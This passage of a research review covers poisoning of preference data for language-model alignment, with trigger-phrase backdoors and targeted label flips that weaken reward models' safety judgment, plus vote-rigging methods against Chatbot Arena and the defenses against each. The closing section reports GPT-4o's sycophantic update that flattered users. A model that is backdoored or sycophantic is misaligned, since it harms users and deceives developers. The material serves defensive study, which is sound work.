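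The attacker first trained a model on the clean data, then reversed the comparisons where that model most strongly favored the winner. After Llama 2 7B had trained on the poisoned data for five passes, GPT-4 rated how harmful its answers were when the trigger phrase was present, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.42 when the attacker chose the comparisons this way and 2.26 when the same number were reversed at random. Random reversals reached 3.43 only when they covered 4% of the data, or about 1,700 comparisons.

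This attacker needs the whole dataset and a model similar to the developer's. The comparisons most useful for attacking Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for two other models, so an ordinary labeler could not easily copy the method. Attacks without a trigger phrase also took far more data than attacks with one. Reversing 25% of the labels, chosen the same way, had about the same effect as reversing a random 50%.

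Pathmanathan and colleagues found that methods developed for image data to filter out unusual records failed in their experiments. Poisoned records tend to form a separate cluster in an image classifier's internal representations, but they did not in these language models, even when 5% of the data was poisoned.

Well-chosen flips can also make a reward model worse at judging safety with little effect on its general quality. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identified 32 safety-related features inside reward models trained on about 102,000 comparisons. It used these features to find the comparisons that were most informative about safety, then reversed a small number of them. Reward models trained on the altered data scored much worse on safety and almost as well as before on ordinary chat. Removing the comparisons that ranked lowest on the same measure improved safety, so developers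 can use the technique too.

### Does the number of bad examples matter, or their share?

Collecting more ordinary feedback helps protect against poisoning only if the number of bad ratings an attacker needs grows with the dataset. If an attacker needs 10% of the data, poisoning a set of a million ratings takes 100,000 bad ones, but if the attacker needs a fixed number, such as 100, that number stays the same however much feedback a company collects.

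Hillel and colleagues found evidence that poisoning requires a fixed number of bad examples, regardless of the dataset's size. In the test with false financial news, 100 bad examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. That is eight percentage points below the result for 200 bad examples out of 2,000, although the share of bad data was a tenth as large. They also cite a 2025 paper by Souly and co-authors, in which attacks on language models needed a nearly constant number of bad samples.

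Their explanation is that the bad examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't counteract them. The Bradley-Terry model behaves similarly. Suppose 100 false labels favor a claim about a company and 20 honest labels oppose it. Maximum likelihood gives the claim a lead of log(100/20), or about 1.6 points, whether the rest of the dataset contains 10,000 labels or 10 million. But if a dataset ten times as large contained 200 honest labels opposing the claim, the claim would fall behind by 0.7 points.

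The number of bad examples should therefore matter most on questions that honest labelers rarely judge, and their share on questions that come up often. This may also explain an apparent conflict with theory. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* reports that Nika and co-authors proved in 2025 that an attacker who adds comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the dataset. That result concerns an attacker who wants to impose a complete target policy, which honest labels would oppose on many questions, and this is a much larger task than planting one claim that nobody else mentions.

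The evidence for a fixed number of poisoned examples is still limited. It comes from tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, with at most 10,000 ordinary examples. Companies with popular chatbots could collect far more feedback than that. The same attacks also had much less effect on open-ended answers.

### What these counts mean for ε

By group privacy, k bad records can at most double the probability of any outcome if kε is no more than ln 2, or about 0.69. The table applies this bound to the experiments, with ε defined for a single record.

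| Attack | Bad records | Share of data | ε per record for a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues, false financial news | 100 | 1% | 0.0069 |
| Hillel and colleagues, invented animal | 200 | 10% | 0.0035 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, chosen flips | 212 | 0.5% | 0.0033 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO data only | about 640 | 1.5% | 0.0011 |

A developer could stop some of these attacks with a larger ε. In the animal test, the false claim's share of multiple-choice answers rose from 5% to 65%, a factor of 13. Any ε below (ln 13)/200, or about 0.013, would rule out such a rise if the false claim's share were also about 5% after private training on honest data.

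Published experiments on private reward learning used values far larger than these. At ε = 0.5 per record, one of the settings that Cho and Sun tested, the guarantee would allow 200 records to multiply a probability by as much as e^100. Private training might still hinder the attack, as it did with some image classifiers, but the guarantee would not explain that protection.

How much error a small ε adds depends on the size of the dataset. By Cho and Sun's bound for linear rewards, leaving out constants, the error from privacy at ε = 0.0035 is about 42 times the ordinary error with 2,000 records, which would make the reward model useless. With a million records, it is only about 8% of the ordinary error. So if attackers need a fixed number of bad examples, a large dataset doesn't protect the developer by itself, but it lets the developer use an ε small enough to protect against them without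 adding much error.

Labeler-level privacy is much easier to achieve if all 200 records come from one person, because ε = 0.69 per labeler then gives the same factor of 2. Useful training with the method of Zhang and colleagues would take roughly 21,000 labelers at ε = 0.69, compared with 144,000 at ε = 0.1.

An attacker can undo this advantage with fake accounts. Spreading the same 200 records over four accounts raises the limit from 2 to 16. With 20 accounts the limit is about a million, and with 200 it is 2^200, which is too large to be useful. To restore the factor of 2 against 200 accounts, the developer would again need ε = 0.0035, now per account.

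### Discarding the riskiest comparisons

Some defenses limit the influence of bad labels without adding noise. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K DPO, which uses the fact that flipping a label always changes the gradient by βv. Before training, the developer scores each comparison by the size of this change, s = β‖v‖, and discards the K comparisons with the highest scores. K must be at least the number of labels the attacker may have flipped.

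An attacker who can only reverse labels can't change any score, because a flip turns v into −v, which has the same length. The developer can calculate all the scores before training from the features alone, without identifying false labels. A softer version of the rule keeps the highest-scoring comparisons but gives them less weight.

Let N be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K discarded scores and s* the highest remaining score. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

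(K·s* + S)/N + K·s*/(N − K).

The first term covers the error from discarding honest comparisons, and the second covers flips among the comparisons that remain. Dividing their sum by the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum, gives a limit on how far the trained weights can move.

This bound alone gives no reason to trim, because by the same reasoning K flips can change the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most S/N, which is always smaller than this bound. A tighter version of the theorem replaces the first term with the actual error from discarding honest comparisons. Trimming improves the guarantee if that error is small and the discarded scores are much higher than the rest, but the developer would need clean labels to measure the error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't rank the methods.

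The bound is also very weak on topics that honest data barely cover, because the curvature in the corresponding directions is close to zero. A small, fixed number of bad examples can succeed on these same topics.

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 of 160,000 Reddit comparisons (30%), which they call a severe stress test. They trained simple models on fixed text features, not full language models. They flipped comparisons at random, targeted those with the highest scores, or chose flips to push the model toward a specific target policy. The table shows how far each trained model's choices among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on clean data, measured by KL divergence, where zero means no difference.

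| Method | Random flips | Highest-scoring flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty for moving far from the start | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K worked very well against the attack on the highest-scoring comparisons because it discarded every false label. The remaining difference of 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, and it was the same when there was no attack but the developer still discarded 48,000 comparisons. The softer version reduced the difference on clean data to 0.007.

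Against the targeted attack, Trim-K did worse than no defense. It removed 20,232 false labels but also 27,768 honest ones, so the share of false labels among the remaining comparisons fell only from 30% to 25%. Combining Trim-K with the penalty helped a great deal, but most of the improvement came from the penalty. Trimming reduced the difference by a further 9%.

Smaller attacks are probably more realistic, and the defenses did little against them. In tests on three datasets of 6,000 comparisons each, targeted attacks on 5% of the labels damaged ordinary DPO less than the penalty did, with or without trimming. At 10% the results were mixed, and at 20% and 30% the penalty clearly helped. In tests of different values of K with 20% of the labels flipped, Trim-K without the penalty usually did best when it discarded nothing. The researchers chose K by comparing the results with a model trained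 on clean data, which a real developer wouldn't have.

Other robust versions of DPO address different problems. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) classify them by the kind of change they allow for, such as noisy labels or a different mix of users. Their proposed method covers changes in user groups, prompts and preferences together, but isn't designed for an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

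rDPO's correction assumes random flips, and it was easily the best method against them, but under the targeted attack it produced a model nearly four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did. For an assumed flip rate of 30%, the correction makes each false label change the gradient 2.5 times as much as in ordinary DPO, which is the factor c(ε) in Zhou and colleagues' analysis of randomized response. A developer who adopts local privacy would therefore use a loss that performs badly when an attacker chooses the flips and bypasses the noise.

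WDPO, which is designed to handle differences between the training data and later use, was the most stable method and the best against the targeted attack. But it differed from the clean model by 0.096 even without an attack, so using it has a drawback even when nobody poisons the data.

None of these tests included an attacker who also writes the prompts, as in Hillel and colleagues' study. Such an attacker could produce pairs of answers with similar features, which would get low scores and escape trimming.

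## Data from public voting sites and real annotators

The experiments on preference data used datasets that researchers could poison freely. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, provides real judgments to test against. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one before the site reveals their names. The site ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the votes. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also provides for sharing conversation data with companies whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models. False votes might therefore affect training as well as the ranking.

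### How many votes move a ranking

An attacker first has to recognize the model they want to promote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that this is fairly easy. Asking "Who are you?" usually reveals the model's family, but the site discards votes on answers that name a model. The researchers instead collected 50 answers to each of many prompts from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words in them. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognized most models more than 95% of the time.

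The researchers then added simulated votes from an attacker to about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted for the target model whenever it seemed to be present and abstained otherwise.

| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to second | 903 | 60,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
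| 129th (lowest) to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

According to the paper's summary, moving a leading model one place up or down takes fewer than 1,000 votes. That holds for six of the eight such moves among the top five, but the other two took 1,236 and 3,125. The 696 votes that put the second model first equal 0.04% of all recorded votes but 3.5% of the votes on that model. As with reward models, a large dataset gives little protection on a question that few of its records bear on.

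An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes most prompts, because any one model appears in only about 1% of battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) shows how to use the other battles. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can change the target's score. If the target has often beaten model S, a false vote for S raises S's score and makes those wins count for more. For each battle, the attacker works out which vote would most help the target catch up with the model just above it.

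With 20,000 extra votes, this method raised target models about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in the target's own battles. A target that never appeared in the new battles still rose five or six places. Min and colleagues write that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a ranking, but their main tests used 20,000. They count every rigged battle as a vote, so their figures are comparable to the number of prompts in the table, not the number of false votes.

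Both studies are simulations that use real records. Neither team cast false votes on the site, and both told the site's operators about the weakness in 2024.

### Actual campaigns

The operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking when the first study appeared, and no confirmed campaign seems to have become public since. The closest case is an anonymous forum poster who claimed to have moved the ranking with automated votes and reportedly made at least $10,000 by betting on the result. The operators replied that their defenses filter out such votes, but apparently didn't say whether they had caught this attack.

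Betting markets give people a financial motive to manipulate public votes. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a market on the betting site Polymarket about which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026, which pays out according to Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on December 31. Castle has a commercial interest in warning about bots, but it also reports confirmed manipulation on other platforms. In June 2026, Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams of one song, which dropped from first to fourth place in a daily chart. A betting market had already paid out on the original result, although nobody has shown that the bettors bought the streams. In July, Reddit said it was revoking nearly two million fake votes a day.

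Late detection would be a problem for reward learning too. A website can delete false votes and recalculate its ranking, but a developer who has already trained a model on them may have to retrain it.

### Limits on accounts and unusual votes

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates the cost of an attack that needs N actions as

(N/m, rounded up) · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector,

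where m is the number of actions allowed per account, c_account and c_action are the costs of an account and an action, and c_detector is the cost of learning to recognize the target, about $440. Login requirements raise the price of an account, rate limits lower m, and puzzles that are hard for bots raise the price of an action.

If accounts cost $1 each and allow 100 prompts, the 45,000 prompts needed to move the second model to first place would take 450 accounts, and the attack would cost about $890. Refusing repeated prompts would raise the cost much more, by $99,000, because the attacker would have to train a new detector for each prompt at about $2.20. But a company promoting its own model could avoid this cost by hiding a recognizable pattern in the model's answers.

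To keep 450 accounts from more than doubling the probability of any outcome, differential privacy would need an ε of about 0.0015 per account.

At the time of the study, the site had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and was adding login and further bot checks. The April 2026 policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the ranking, but doesn't describe defenses against rigging. Arena invites visitors in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like. The site may have good reasons to keep its defenses secret. People may use the site differently if identity checks take away their anonymity, and no check on accounts stops an attacker from paying real people to vote.

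Sites can also look for unusual voting. One test calculates how probable a user's choices would be for an ordinary voter, and flags the user if fewer than 1% of simulated ordinary voters make choices as improbable. This catches attackers who vote at random in battles that don't include their target, but they can avoid detection by following the public ranking in those battles. The researchers therefore suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that the site can detect anyone who copies them. Adding more noise to the scores catches more attackers but shows honest visitors a less accurate ranking.

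Min and colleagues got around the basic test by making about 20% of their votes normal. Detection accuracy fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. They also tried discarding every vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on the existing scores. The target still rose six or seven places. This filter also distorts honest results. If 75% of voters prefer one model to another, it discards the other 25% of votes, and the favorite appears to win every time.

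A developer can instead estimate how reliable each person is. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users answers from two models of different quality. If attentive users prefer the stronger model with average probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2).

With μ = 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in about 70 of 100 comparisons, while a user who clicks at random picks it in about 50. The developer estimates η for every user and trains only on labels from users whose estimate is above some threshold.

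This model describes careless annotators, not hostile ones. An attacker who judges 95 comparisons honestly and lies in the other five, which concern one company, would look attentive. An honest user who likes the two models equally would look careless under the simplest version, which assumes μ is the same for everyone. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their prompts differ too much for that assumption to hold.

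A developer who combines such a filter with differential privacy has to make the filter private too, because one person's labels can change whose data it keeps.

### Discounting people who usually agree

Fake accounts run by one person tend to vote alike, so some rules give less weight to agreement among similar people. The best-known example is Community Notes, which the social network X uses to decide which user-written corrections appear under posts. Its core model predicts user u's rating of note n as

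μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generously the user rates, and f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that shared viewpoints don't explain, and the note appears if i_n is high enough. The fitting procedure penalizes large values of i_n more heavily than large viewpoint values, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible.

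As a simplified example, suppose 900 users are at one end of the scale and 100 at the other, and 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small one approve of a note. Its overall approval is 82%, but i_n roughly reflects the midpoint between the two camps' approval rates, which is only 50%. A note that 70% of each camp approved of would score higher. If an attacker adds 100 approving accounts to the large camp, the first note's midpoint rises only to 50.5%.

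But if those accounts first rate other notes the way the small camp does, and then all approve of this one, approval in that camp rises to 55% and the midpoint to 72.5%. The rule makes it much harder for a crowd to win by numbers alone, but it gives each member of a small camp more influence. Labeler-level privacy would therefore need more noise, because the noise has to hide the influence of even the most influential person.

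Discounting can suppress the preferences of an honest minority, as can robust estimators that discard outliers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labelers use screen readers and all prefer answers without tables, while the other 950 don't care and split evenly. Answers without tables win by 525 votes to 475. If a rule counts the 50 as one vote because they always agree, the result is 476 to 475, nearly a tie. This loss matters less for Community Notes, which is meant to find notes that people with opposing views both consider helpful. But a chatbot developer often wants to know what a particular group needs.

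### Errors that line up without a plot

Honest labelers can also push a model in the same wrong direction. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets in which the same people judged identical or very similar items more than once. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

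In the dataset of harm ratings from 100 people, such errors did not cancel out the way random errors largely would over many labelers. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent labelers when hiring.

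This doesn't prove that the consistent labelers were right. Someone who rates everything 100 never contradicts themselves, which could account for part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Filtering could even backfire as a defense against manipulation, because coalition members following a script would be perfectly consistent.

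Working conditions may also produce shared errors. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressed or distressed labelers may start to reward different answers, such as those that offer immediate emotional validation, but they have no data on this yet. They point out that averaging does not remove a shift in one direction, even if labelers err independently, and that correlated errors also make a large sample less informative. By the standard formula, n labelers whose errors have a correlation of ρ give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, 1,000 labelers are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

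Voters on Arena may share a bias toward answers that look impressive. Surge AI, which sells labeling services and so has a stake in the matter, disagreed with 52% of a sample of 500 votes and attributed this to a preference for long, heavily formatted answers. Arena tries to correct for this bias by adding style to its Bradley-Terry model, which separates a model's score from the effect of its formatting, but this doesn't stop rigging. In Min and colleagues' simulations, rigging raised one model 13 places in a ranking that corrected for length, compared with nine places without the correction.

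The best-documented case of shared bias in a deployed chatbot is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025. The model became sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and anger, and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't attribute the problem to a coordinated campaign.

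Limiting each user's influence would not have fixed this. Suppose a million users each compare a flattering answer with a frank one, and 52% choose flattery. Even at ε = 0.001 per user, a hundred times stricter than in the earlier examples, the exponential mechanism almost certainly picks flattery, because it leads by 40,000 votes. The fitted reward for flattery is only 0.08 points higher, but with η = 10 that makes flattering answers more than twice as common. Differential privacy is designed to preserve patterns that many people share, whether or not they are mistakes.

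The warning signs at OpenAI came from a much smaller group, some expert testers who felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of its release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. It later said it would treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the numbers looked good.
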